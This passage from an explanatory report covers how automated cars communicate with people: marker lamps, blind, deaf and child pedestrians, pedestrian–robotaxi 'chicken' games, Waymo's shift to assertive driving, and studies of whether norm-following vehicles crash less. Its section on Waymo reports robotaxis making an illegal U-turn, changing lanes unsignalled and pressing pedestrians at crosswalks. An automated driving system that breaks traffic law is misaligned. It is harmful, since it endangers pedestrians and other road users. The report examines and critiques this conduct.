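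On 20 October the Chinese industry ministry proposed a replacement. Gasgoo's *Official Stance* (2026) reports that only cars at Level 3 and above could have cyan lamps, which would come on automatically and which the driver couldn't switch by hand. 消费日报's *智驾“小蓝灯”迎来新国标* (2026) gives the suggested start date as 1 January 2028.

### Should automated cars carry a label?

One reason to label automated cars is to help people predict what they will do. A pedestrian who knows that nobody is driving won't wait for a nod, and a driver who has met many labelled cars may learn that they stop fully at every stop sign. Without labels, people can't easily learn how automated cars behave, because they can't tell which cars are automated. Labels also have uses beyond etiquette. A police officer who sees someone reading behind the wheel needs to know whether that is allowed, and an ambulance crew needs to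 know whether there is a driver they can call out to. In October 2025, the UN working party's chair and several national experts backed lamps visible from all sides, so that pedestrians as well as police could see them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *SAE J3134 Automated Driving System (ADS) marker lamp*.

Public support for making automated vehicles identifiable is strong. Jack Stilgoe, who studies technology policy at University College London, reported that 87% of about 4,800 people surveyed in Britain agreed that it must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving itself. In a much smaller group of experts, only 44% agreed. A Chinese survey of 4,865 people, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, found 83.6% in favour of marker lamps.

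The main objection is that a label changes how people treat the car. Some of the answers in the Chinese survey suggest more caution: 64.0% of drivers agreed that they would change lanes to keep away from an automated vehicle, and 78.1% of cyclists that they would slow down. Other reports suggest the reverse. AI透视镜 (2026), in *工信部要求全面禁止乘用车安装智驾小蓝灯*, a self-published Chinese commentary, says that drivers cut in on cars showing the lamp so often that many owners switched it off. It gives no figures, and people may also have cut in because those cars left large gaps. (Whether people exploit cars that they expect to yield is the subject of the next section.)

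Extra caution around automated vehicles isn't always safer, either. In the same Chinese survey, 72.3% of pedestrians hesitated on seeing one. If the car has stopped for a pedestrian who hesitates, it may predict that she isn't crossing and start moving just as she decides to cross. Changing lanes to get away from a robotaxi also carries a risk.

A label also helps only if people have accurate beliefs about how automated vehicles behave. The truck driver in the Las Vegas shuttle crash already knew that the shuttle was automated, so a turquoise lamp would not have corrected his mistake about where it would stop. Labels matter less for Waymo's cars, since most people in the cities where they operate can already recognise them by their roof sensors. They are more useful on ordinary-looking cars that switch between a human driver and software during a trip.

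### Blind, deaf and young pedestrians

Nearly everything described so far depends on people seeing the car. Blind pedestrians listen for cars, but most robotaxis are electric and quiet at low speed. UN rules require electric cars to make an artificial sound up to about 20 km/h, but not when they are standing still. The US standard also covers stationary cars unless they are in park. Under the UN rules, a blind person in Europe may not be able to tell whether a robotaxi has stopped to let them cross or the road is empty, so the person and the car may both keep waiting.

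A spoken message could fill that gap, but it reaches everybody in earshot, and several cars talking at once would drown out the traffic noise that blind people rely on. *Towards Inclusive External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Pedestrians with Vision Impairments* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2020) reports a workshop with six people who had vision impairments, followed by a virtual-reality experiment with 33 people, including eight with vision impairments. Trust and understanding improved when every relevant vehicle communicated rather than just one. That supports treating each lane separately, because a message from the nearest car can't reassure someone about the second lane. The car in the second lane has to send its own message, so this works only if the cars in both lanes have the equipment.

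Deaf pedestrians can see a car brake, but they may not hear it approach from behind, and a horn is no use to many of them. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) studied deaf and hard-of-hearing people crossing in front of an automated vehicle with visual and audible displays. In deciding when to cross, 24 said they relied mainly on the displays, 22 of them on the visual one, and only 3 said they relied solely on cues such as the car's movement. Roadside studies of ordinary traffic find nearly the reverse. The difference may partly be because the display was new and prominent in the experiment, and people often misjudge what guided their decisions. If the finding holds on real streets, though, a display would help deaf pedestrians more than most people, but would also put them at greater risk when it is wrong.

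Young children can't read "STOPPING", and they are also worse at judging movement. John Wann, Damian Poulter and Catherine Purcell found in 2011 that children of primary-school age may fail to detect an approaching car if it is travelling at more than about 20 mph. Early braking helps here too. In the worked example, the car that brakes more gently drops below 20 mph about 20 metres before the line, compared with only about 10 metres for the car that brakes harder. A child may also mistake a lit symbol of a walking figure for the green figure at a pedestrian crossing, which is supposed to mean that traffic in every lane has stopped.

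## What happens when people expect the car to give way

If an automated vehicle brakes early for everyone and makes its plan obvious, people may learn that they can step out in front of it or cut in ahead of it. Whether they should do so depends on how sure they are that it will stop.

### The crossing as a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car that reach a crossing together face a similar choice. Each would rather go first, but both would much rather wait than collide. The table gives invented payoffs in seconds, with the pedestrian's first. Whoever waits loses 10 seconds. A collision is as bad for the pedestrian as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months, and a tenth as bad for the driver.

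| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −10, −10 | −10, 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out | 0, −10 | −10,000,000, −1,000,000 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither party would gain by changing its choice alone. Either the pedestrian waits and the car goes, or she steps out and the car yields. The payoffs don't determine which outcome happens, so people rely on law and etiquette.

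Let *q* be the probability that the car fails to stop if she steps out, *H* the harm from a collision and *S* the time she saves. She gains by stepping out when

*q* × *H* < *S*.

With the figures in the table, she gains by stepping out only if *q* is below one in a million. Suppose human drivers with enough room to stop fail to do so once in 10,000 times, because they are drunk, distracted or unwilling. Stepping out then loses her 1,000 seconds on average to save 10, so she waits. If an automated car fails only once in 10 million times, the average loss is 1 second, so she goes.

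She acts on her estimate of *q*, which may be wrong. A car that is too close to stop will hit her, however cautious its software is.

### Millard-Ball's prediction

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Millard-Ball used this game to argue that pedestrians will take priority over automated cars. His summary for city planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians now usually yield even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or not looking. An automated car won't be drunk or inattentive, and it obeys the law. If it has room to brake, people can cross in front of it wherever they like. Being unpredictable even helps them, because one step into the road may be enough to make the car slow down.

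Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three futures that Millard-Ball considered. Walking could become the quickest way to get around city centres, with cars dropping people at the edge. Cities could instead protect traffic with fences and fines for pedestrians. Or people could keep driving themselves, because an automated car would take too long.

The cars wait longer when more people are crossing. Suppose a car needs 8 seconds in which nobody steps out, and people arrive at random. By the formula used earlier for gaps in traffic, the car waits about 9 seconds on average if someone arrives every 6 seconds, but about 99 seconds if someone arrives every 2 seconds. Gridlock is therefore a risk outside a stadium or on a shopping street, but not on most residential roads.

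The prediction also requires pedestrians to know which cars are automated, as The Drive pointed out. Suppose one in 100 of the cars a pedestrian takes to be automated has a human driver. Her average *q* rises to about 1.1 in a million, just enough to make waiting the better choice. A label would remove this doubt, but Volvo planned in 2016 to leave its first automated cars unmarked so that other drivers wouldn't take advantage of them.

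### Why a yielding car needs a credible threat

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018) turned the single choice into a series, which they called sequential chicken. The pedestrian and the car approach the same point along two lines of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. Each loses a fixed number of seconds if they collide, and slowing down takes a little extra time.

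The model works backwards from the collision point. For each pair of positions, it calculates how likely each party should be to slow down so that neither could do better by changing. When neither has given way, the probability of slowing down rises as they get closer but never reaches 100%. As soon as one slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first.

A car's credible threat to pedestrians is the small chance that it won't slow down. If that chance is zero, a pedestrian who knows this should always cross, and the car can't move forward until people stop arriving. This applies most to a car with a very altruistic social value orientation.

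With the payoffs in the table, even a tiny chance that the car won't yield is enough to deter a pedestrian. If the car was programmed not to yield in one of every 500,000 encounters, a pedestrian who stepped out would lose 20 seconds on average, so she should wait. But if a fleet programmed this way met a million pedestrians a week and a tenth of them stepped out anyway, it would deliberately hit about ten people a year, which no regulator or company could accept.

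Fox's group has therefore looked for milder penalties, such as the small water pistols proposed in the 2018 paper. Later work suggests that a car can deter people by coming uncomfortably close without touching them. That would still frighten people, and it leaves less room for error if someone stumbles.

In the model, whoever has less to lose also has an advantage. When a heavy vehicle meets a pedestrian, the vehicle yields less often. This reflects bargaining power and doesn't imply that the vehicle should go first.

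### What people did in experiments

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), 55 people played an online game in which their car and an automated one met at a one-lane bridge. The car that started closer to the bridge had the right of way. In each of 20 rounds, players earned 13 cents, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. If a player drove onto the bridge, the automated car backed off it.

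About 85% of players took the automated car's turn at least once. Most of the 18 players whose car always backed off kept taking its turn, and one called the car "completely submissive". Only 32% of that group thought their own driving had been fair.

When any of the other 37 players took the car's turn, the car retaliated by honking throughout the next round and blocking the bridge for about 18 seconds. Most players in this group soon stopped taking its turn, and 73% of the group considered their own driving fair. The method would be hard to use on a street, where a car seldom meets the same person twice in a row and blocking the road would also delay its passengers and everyone behind it.

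*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested sequential chicken with a real vehicle instead of an online game, where players can't get hurt. Twenty-seven people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, about a seventh of walking pace. Participants had to put a foot on every floor tile, which slowed them too. An operator on board could cut the power.

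People became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the model predicts. They behaved as if a collision were only as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas on a real road it should be as bad as losing millions of seconds. This may be because the vehicle was slow, because an operator was present, or because people disliked near misses that the model counts as collisions.

Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, but this doesn't show who would normally win, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, which pushed the result towards an even split. The three emergency stops are more informative. In each case the participant had deliberately tested the operator, and said they would have been less aggressive without an operator there to stop the vehicle. They behaved as Millard-Ball predicts people will when they are sure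 a car will stop.

Surveys suggest the same. In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) asked 998 drivers in China and South Korea how willing they were to drive aggressively towards other vehicles. The drivers said they were more willing to do so towards automated vehicles than towards human drivers. But people don't always do what they say they would. In a field experiment with a hidden driver, pedestrians took about as long to decide whether to cross in front of an apparently driverless car as in front of an ordinary one.

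### What happens on real streets

Drivers seem to cut in closer to automated cars, as Alhuraish and colleagues found in the comparison described earlier. The gap was under 10 metres in 68.0% of the cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars and 51.8% of the others. Yet the most dangerous gaps, those under 5 metres, were rarer in front of Waymo's cars (9.1% of cut-ins, compared with 14.4%).

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car they know will give way, or they may correctly judge that it will brake smoothly and so need less room. The researchers also note that Waymo's cars leave longer gaps, which gives other drivers more space to enter. The drivers who cut in were usually going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking at that moment. This makes a short gap less dangerous, unless the driver then brakes. The recordings come from a dataset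 published in 2021, when few drivers had much experience of robotaxis, so they can't show what people have learned since.

In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger said the car "doesn't dare to compete for lanes" and that other drivers dare to cut in front of it. Another remembered a robotaxi standing still for more than 30 minutes while it let others go.

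Pedestrians in San Francisco can't yet assume that a robotaxi will stop. In late 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested this more than 20 times at a marked crosswalk by stepping off the kerb and waiting. Waymo's cars stopped about three times in ten, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. With so few tries, the true rate at that crosswalk could be from about 15% to 50%. According to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, the video shows that many human drivers didn't stop there either.

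But Fowler could make a Waymo stop by darting into the road. If cars drive past people who wait politely but brake for people who run out, people learn to run out. Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a person means to cross, such as forward motion, and may not stop if other cars alongside don't. The second point has some merit, since those other cars could hit someone who crosses in front of a stopped Waymo.

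Yielding can also lead to a rear-end collision when the driver behind isn't ready for it. In August 2026, a driver in Denver hit the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*).

### Waymo's more assertive driving

The wish to make these cars less cautious dates back to at least 2015, when Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, called its prototypes "a little more cautious than they need to be". Google was already making them creep forward at stop signs and pause less often, according to Fortune (2015). Human drivers had hit them from behind in 12 of their 16 minor accidents.

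In the first half of 2025, people in San Francisco noticed a larger change in Waymo's cars, which had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, as many human drivers do (SFist, 2025). William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness".

Waymo confirmed the change. In Highways News' *Driverless taxis "beginning to react like humans" in San Francisco*, David Margines, a director of product management, said the company had expected a trade-off between obeying traffic law and journey time, but "it wasn't that at all". He argued that assertive drivers are more predictable because they do what others expect. In December 2025 his colleague Chris Ludwick told the Wall Street Journal that Waymo wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive",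 which he said was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

The same article, Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes what residents and police had seen:

- A man on a crosswalk was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed its front.
- At a multilane four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting for its own turn. This is the piggybacking that Nissan's researchers had described nine years earlier.
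- The same car then changed lanes without signalling.
- Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn.

One resident had also heard from a friend that a Waymo rolled through a stop sign, though Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents, but said the cars can now make sensible exceptions to the rules, such as crossing a double yellow line to get past a delivery truck blocking their way. Some passengers were pleased. One who had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck now thought they drove at least as well as an Uber driver.

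Some of these examples have more to do with etiquette than others. Drivers expect other cars to piggyback and to pass a stopped truck, so a car that does both may well be easier to predict. Changing lanes without signalling makes it harder to predict.

### Did the change make the cars safer?

According to SFist, Waymo said its data showed that driving more like humans had made its cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data. Neither Margines nor Ludwick gave figures for crashes or near misses before and after the change.

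The crash figures that Waymo does publish are reassuring, but they don't show whether assertive driving made crashes more common. By the end of 2025, Waymo estimated that its cars had been in 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. That estimate combines several years of cautious and assertive driving. Understanding AI also reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026, after the change to more assertive driving. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a red light. Assertiveness can't have caused many of those 24. But without a matching count from before the change, the review can't show whether other kinds of crash became more or less common.

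Near misses are even harder to compare. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Such incidents weren't new, though. Flyingpenguin's blog post *The Waymo Problem* cites a 2024 NBC survey in which nearly a quarter of 30 San Francisco crossing guards said they had had close calls with Waymos. A useful comparison would count near misses per pedestrian encountered at the same crossings with the old software and the new.

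### Exploitation, or a fairer share of the street?

Someone who steps onto a crosswalk in front of a robotaxi may only be using a right that human drivers often ignore. California law requires drivers to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk. If automated cars reliably stop, the change Millard-Ball predicts would partly mean that pedestrians get the priority the law already gives them. The players who drove onto the bridge during the other car's turn had no such right.

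The delay also matters less if the robotaxi is empty, as it often is, but people behind it still lose time. If a robotaxi waits 10 seconds for one person and holds up a bus with 40 passengers, the passengers lose 400 seconds in total.

Stepping out becomes a safety problem when people are wrong about *q*, or when someone else has to react. A person who gets used to robotaxis may step out in front of a human driver who isn't looking. Researchers quoted by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International are simulating streets with both kinds of car, and their models suggest that the inconsistency between them could cause more crashes during the transition.

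Even a car that detects a pedestrian promptly needs distance to stop. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from about 17 mph to under 6. Waymo's model estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. If the Waymo had been going just under 16 mph and had braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped in time. Approaching a school slightly more slowly can therefore matter more than how readily a car yields.

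When a car drives assertively, its passenger saves time and the person on foot bears most of the danger, which depends on the car's speed. A car that pulls away gently behind a pedestrian is moving at about 1 metre per second after one second, and can stop within 10 centimetres. It may startle people. A car that keeps going at 35 mph towards someone with a foot on the crosswalk needs more than 17 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard and instantly, and could kill someone who misjudges it. Taking its turn promptly at a four-way stop puts nobody on foot at risk if the crosswalks are clear, and avoids the long pauses that lead two drivers to start together.

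Phil Koopman, who researches automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, responded to Waymo's defence of its behaviour at Fowler's crosswalk. He proposed that its cars stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road in a marked crosswalk. People would then have no reason to dart out, and the cars would treat older or more hesitant pedestrians the same as bold ones. Koopman thinks this might also encourage human drivers to stop. Until those drivers do, the robotaxi would have to avoid inviting people into a lane where other cars are still moving.

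## Whether norm-following vehicles collide less

Waymo says its cars became safer when they started to drive more like people, but it has published no before-and-after figures, so the public evidence comes from experiments and simulations. A direct test would count collisions for two vehicles that differ only in whether they follow familiar norms, with both meeting the same kinds of people many times. The closest studies each lack at least one part of this design. They test parts of the chain set out earlier, in which a vehicle follows familiar norms, people predict it better, fewer signals are misread and fewer collisions follow.

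### A car that responds to the other driver

Contingent driving adjusts to what the other party has just done, instead of always yielding or always going. At Cornell University, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, tested its effect on 50 New York drivers. Each wore a virtual-reality headset, used a real steering wheel and pedals, and met an automated car 12 times at junctions with yield signs but no lights. The car matched the driver's speed on the approach so that both would arrive together. It then did one of three things:

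- The contingent version used a neural network, trained on recordings of human drivers meeting each other, to decide whether to go. If the answer was no, it kept slowing and asked the network again.
- The always-yield version slowed down, crept to the edge of the junction at a constant speed, and then drove through.
- The never-yield version drove straight through.

After each encounter, the drivers rated how familiar the car's behaviour was and how they had felt. The table shows how the contingent car's average ratings differed from those of the other two.

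| Rating | Against always-yield | Against never-yield |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (0 to 10) | 0.97 higher | 0.86 higher |
| Relaxation | 0.55 higher | 0.90 higher |
| Stress | 0.49 lower | 0.78 lower |
| Hesitance | 0.39 lower | No clear difference |

Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, drivers hesitated no more in front of a car that never yielded than in front of one that behaved like a person. One driver said it was easy to know what to do because the car that never yielded went ahead so firmly. A car can therefore be predictable without being considerate, but one that never yields is dangerous if somebody fails to get out of its way.

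The always-yield car confused people because it kept creeping forward. One driver couldn't tell whether it would wait or slowly pass through. It reminded another driver of meeting a Waymo at a junction in San Francisco, where the two cars stood facing each other for up to 30 seconds.

*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) uses the driving data from the same experiment. When its counts are added up, the human driver went first in 58% of encounters with the contingent car, 76% with the always-yield car and 5% with the never-yield car. The always-yield car therefore went first almost a quarter of the time, presumably because the driver waited and the car crept through. The contingent car responded to right of way, or to drivers who insisted on it. With that car, the driver went first in 69% of encounters where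 the layout gave the driver priority and 45% where it gave the car priority.

In interviews, 46 of the 50 drivers said order of arrival helped them decide whether to yield, and 36 mentioned which way the other car was turning. Only four mentioned the legal rule that the car on the left gives way when two cars arrive together. A car that followed only the legal rule would surprise many of these drivers.

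The experiment supports the idea that a car trained on human driving feels familiar and causes less stress, but it offers much less support for the idea that such a car collides less. Yang and colleagues analysed feelings, and Broaddus and colleagues sorted each encounter by which car went first, so they had no category for a crash.

### A controller that predicts people but puzzles them

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) counted collisions in a merging experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*. They tested 20 people in pairs in virtual reality, with one vehicle on a motorway and the other joining from a ramp. Each person drove 40 trials, half against the other participant and half against an automated car, but the researchers told them they would meet only each other.

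The automated car used an interaction-aware controller, a well-known type of planner that predicts how a human driver would respond to each manoeuvre the car might make, then chooses the manoeuvre that scores best.

Drivers collided with another driver in 3 of 400 trials (1%) and with the automated car in 11 of 400 (3%). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few collisions, the automated car's true rate could be anywhere from about the same as a human driver's to some 20 times higher. Reliably detecting a difference between 1% and 3% would take about 770 trials of each kind. Because two participants shared every human trial, those 400 trials were only 200 encounters. If the three collisions happened in separate encounters, the rate per encounter was 1.5%.

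Participants looked at the automated car for longer than at a human-driven one, and they felt safe less often after merging with it. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that differently coloured cars behaved differently. One wrote that an automated car "didn't know what he wanted to do". So the less predictable car may also have been in more collisions, as the chain implies.

But poor control could explain both results. The researchers had to retune the controller for their simulator, and one participant described the automated cars as slowing down, skidding and crashing. The researchers also left the 14 collisions out of their other analyses, so the results don't show whether drivers had misread the car before they hit it. The controller also wasn't designed to follow etiquette. The experiment mainly shows that a car can have a model of human drivers and still be hard for them to read.

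### The Tsinghua crossing game

The largest test comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play one another in 3,456 computer games of about six seconds each. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on straight paths that crossed at right angles. Players controlled only their speed, using the + and − keys, up to 3 metres per second for the pedestrian and 6 for the vehicle (about 22 km/h).

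Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gained 50 points. If they collided, the pedestrian scored −150 for the game and the vehicle scored −100.

With these payoffs, players can gain by taking risks that would be absurd on a road. If we ignore the cost of changing speed, a player scores 100 for going first and 50 for waiting. The pedestrian therefore gains by pushing ahead if the chance of a collision is below 20%, and the vehicle gains if it is below 25%. In the earlier example of a pedestrian playing chicken with a car, the chance had to be below one in a million.

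Yang and colleagues compared games that went well with games that went badly, and found three principles that distinguished them.

**Outcome predictability.** In good games, it soon became clear who would go first. A neural network trained on the games estimated the probability *p* of each possible outcome at every moment: pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision. The uncertainty is

*h* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

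If the probabilities are 50%, 45% and 5%, *h* is 1.23. If they are 95%, 4% and 1%, it is 0.32. The researchers added up *h* over a game, and a total below 5.27 marked a good game.

**Value alignment.** In good games, one player claimed priority and the other gave way. The researchers expressed this through social value orientation, which they calculated from movement alone:

tan θ = *r*(other)/*r*(self),

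where *r*(other) = *e*^(α × other's average speed) and *r*(self) = *e*^(α × own average speed) × *e*^(α × own current speed − *v*). The factor α puts pedestrians and vehicles on a similar scale, and *v* is the average speed in the human games. If both players have the same scaled average speed so far, someone now moving 1 unit above *v* has an angle of about 20°, and someone 1 unit below it has an angle of about 70°. The two angles add up to 90°, which is the researchers' target. Two players who both race have a total of 40°, and two who both hold back have a total of 140°.

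A weakness of the target is that two players can meet it without either giving way. If both keep to speed *v*, their angles are 45° each, which add up to 90°, even though they may be about to collide.

**Advantage awareness.** In good games, the player who started closer or faster usually went first. Yang and colleagues therefore advised the vehicle to speed up at the start if it had the advantage and otherwise keep its speed. Later in the game, the vehicle could be more assertive because the pedestrian had more to lose. This advice matches how people played, but a real car following it at a marked crosswalk would often take priority that the law gives to the pedestrian.

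### Scores, estimates and collisions

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the principles helped five small language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini, to play. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers took 6,924 moments from the recorded games and let a model control one player for the next two seconds while the other followed the recorded path. Because the recorded player couldn't react, this test can't show whether people would have understood the model's movements.

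Given only a description of the game, four of the five models had a higher estimated probability of collision than the human players. Telling the models to fear collisions lowered the estimates, but the models then went first too rarely. When the prompt included the three principles, three of those four models had estimates below the human level and still went first as often as people did. The fourth went first more often than people did, and its estimate was no longer significantly higher than theirs.

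These estimates can help to rank the models, but they don't show how often any of them would crash. They come from the same neural network, and the researchers smoothed its output in a way that raises small probabilities. If the network originally gave the three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, the smoothing would turn the 1% chance of a collision into 16%.

For a live test, the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under four different prompts. Another 24 people each played 18 games against each network, for a total of 432 games per network. The two players' joint score with the norm-following network was 43% higher than in games between two people and nearly four times as high as with the basic-prompt network. But it was only 12% higher than with the network based on the prompt that stressed fear of collisions, so simple caution accounted for more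 than four-fifths of the improvement over the basic version.

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many games ended in a collision, but we can calculate limits from the scores. A collision gives the pair −250 points, while a game without one gives them between 50 and 150. Based on the average scores the supplement lists for every participant, two people together scored about 83 points per game. If a share *c* of games ended in collisions, 83 can be at most 150(1 − *c*) − 250*c*, so *c* can't be above 17%. The table gives limits for the live games, calculated the same way.

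| Players | Joint score | Lowest possible collision rate | Highest possible collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 83 | 0% | 17% |
| Person and basic network | about 30 | about 6% | 30% |
| Person and cautious network | about 106 | 0% | 11% |
| Person and norm-following network | about 119 | 0% | 8% |

The norm-following network almost certainly collided less often than the basic one, since their ranges barely overlap. It is unclear whether it collided less often than people did. The whole 43% gain could have come from players wasting fewer points on changes of speed. People who played against the norm-following network averaged 68 points and the network about 51, which suggests it often let them go first.

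The researchers found these principles themselves and wrote them into a prompt, so their imitation agents are a purer test of learned norms. They trained four such agents on the human games, and none did as well as the norm-following network when the agents played one another. The agent trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because its training games included no recoveries from a bad start. Imitation planners for real cars have the same problem. But no people took part in these contests, so the imitation agents' low scores don't show that people would misread them.

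The supplement also describes two agents trained by reinforcement learning. The estimated probability of a collision settled at about 5% for the agent whose reward included the principles and about 15% for the one whose reward didn't. But the first agent was also penalized twice as heavily for a high estimated probability of collision, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the norms from that of the penalty.

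### Simulations that report lower risk

*Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported a safety gain from a different kind of social behaviour. Its planner estimates the risk from each road user, gives more weight to vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, and combines the results to decide how to drive. The researchers tested it on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for testing planners. Overall risk fell by 26.3%, and risk to vulnerable road users by 22.9%.

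HKUST, the Hong Kong university that led the work, reports that the simulated cars also finished their tasks 13.9% faster and cut potential harm to people such as pedestrians and cyclists by 51.7%. In the paper's abstract, however, 51.7% is the improvement in how well the system protected vulnerable people in accidents, which is a narrower claim than a fall in their overall risk.

A planner can lower calculated risk without preventing any collisions. Suppose a car in simulation hits ten people both with and without the new planner, but hits them more slowly with it. If the expected harm from each collision falls by a quarter, so does the total harm. That would still be a benefit, but it wouldn't come from people understanding the car's signals better.

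The planner's designers also set its weights and can change them to suit a country's laws and customs, so it is closer to the ranked rules and costs described earlier than to a norm learned from human driving. The result supports giving pedestrians more protection, but the study didn't test whether pedestrians understand the car.

The choice of comparison matters too. An older simulation study, *Towards social autonomous vehicles*, reported that its socially inspired method of avoiding collisions was 78.52% more efficient than one based on a random walk, but almost any sensible driver would do better than a car that moves at random.

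The next table grades the main studies against the four links.

| Study | Links it tested | Evidence about collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Cornell | First and second: the car felt familiar, but a never-yield car caused no more hesitation | None |
| Scarì and colleagues | Second and fourth, using a car that people found hard to read | 11 against 3, not significant |
| Yang and colleagues, Tsinghua, live games | All four at once, in a keyboard game | Probably fewer than the basic network; unclear against people |
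| Yang and colleagues, Tsinghua, replays | First only, because the other player couldn't react | Estimated probabilities |
| Lu and colleagues | None directly | Calculated risk |

None of these tests counted misread signals, the third link. If a norm-following car did crash less in one of them, the result would not show whether people had understood the car better or it had driven more cautiously.

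### What a field trial would need

A company could settle the question on public roads by comparing two versions of its software, but it would need an enormous number of miles. Let *R* be the crash rate of the norm-following version divided by that of the other version. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, with both versions driving the same distance, the comparison group needs about

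*N* = 7.85 × (1 + 1/*R*)/(ln *R*)²

crashes. For a 20% reduction, *R* is 0.8 and *N* is about 355.

The table shows how many miles this takes for different outcomes. The first row uses a rate of 0.44 front-to-rear injury crashes per million miles, roughly what Waymo's cars had up to January 2025. The second and third rows use Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes. The last uses the 2023 US road death rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles, from *Simulating the Unseen* (2025).

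| What the trial counts | Reduction to detect | Events per million miles | Events needed | Miles in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear injury crashes | 20% | 0.44 | 355 | 800 million |
| All injury crashes | 5% | 0.67 | 6,100 | 9 billion |
| Injury crashes caused by misread signals | 50% | 0.067 | 49 | 730 million |
| Deaths | 20% | 0.0126 | 355 | 28 billion |

The second and third rows show the same benefit, from the earlier example in which misread signals cause 10% of crashes and etiquette prevents half of them. A trial that counts every injury crash would need 9 billion miles per group to detect this benefit. If investigators could reliably identify the crashes caused by misread signals, 730 million miles per group would be enough. Better crash investigation could therefore shorten the trial more than a much larger fleet would.

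Even for the first row, a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need eight years to cover the 1.6 billion miles for both groups, and a fleet of 20,000 would need less than two. The company would probably change its software many times in that time.

To make the comparison fair, the company could choose at random each day which version each car runs, so that both versions are tested on the same streets and in the same weather and traffic. Both would need the same sensors and hard limits, and similar speeds. Otherwise, the norm-following version might collide less only because it drives more slowly. The people who judge what caused each crash shouldn't know which version the car was running.

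However, randomising by car could miss a benefit that comes from familiarity, because people can't learn what to expect if half the robotaxis in a city follow one style and half follow another. Giving each city a single version would solve this, but cities differ in many other ways, and a trial in ten cities provides only ten units to compare, however many miles the cars drive.

Researchers could collect some of the evidence much sooner. They could test whether people predict one version better by showing them recordings that stop just before a car yields or goes, and asking what it will do next. They could look for misread signals by counting how often a pedestrian steps out and jumps back, or two drivers both start and then stop. These events would help explain why one version did or didn't crash less.

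### Hard braking as a substitute for crashes

Because crashes are rare, researchers often count hard braking instead. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard braking by vehicles using Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. On California's local roads, drivers braked hard about once every 33 miles and police reported about 7.5 crashes per million miles, so hard braking was about 4,000 times as common. At that rate, a car would record 355 hard-braking events in about 12,000 miles.

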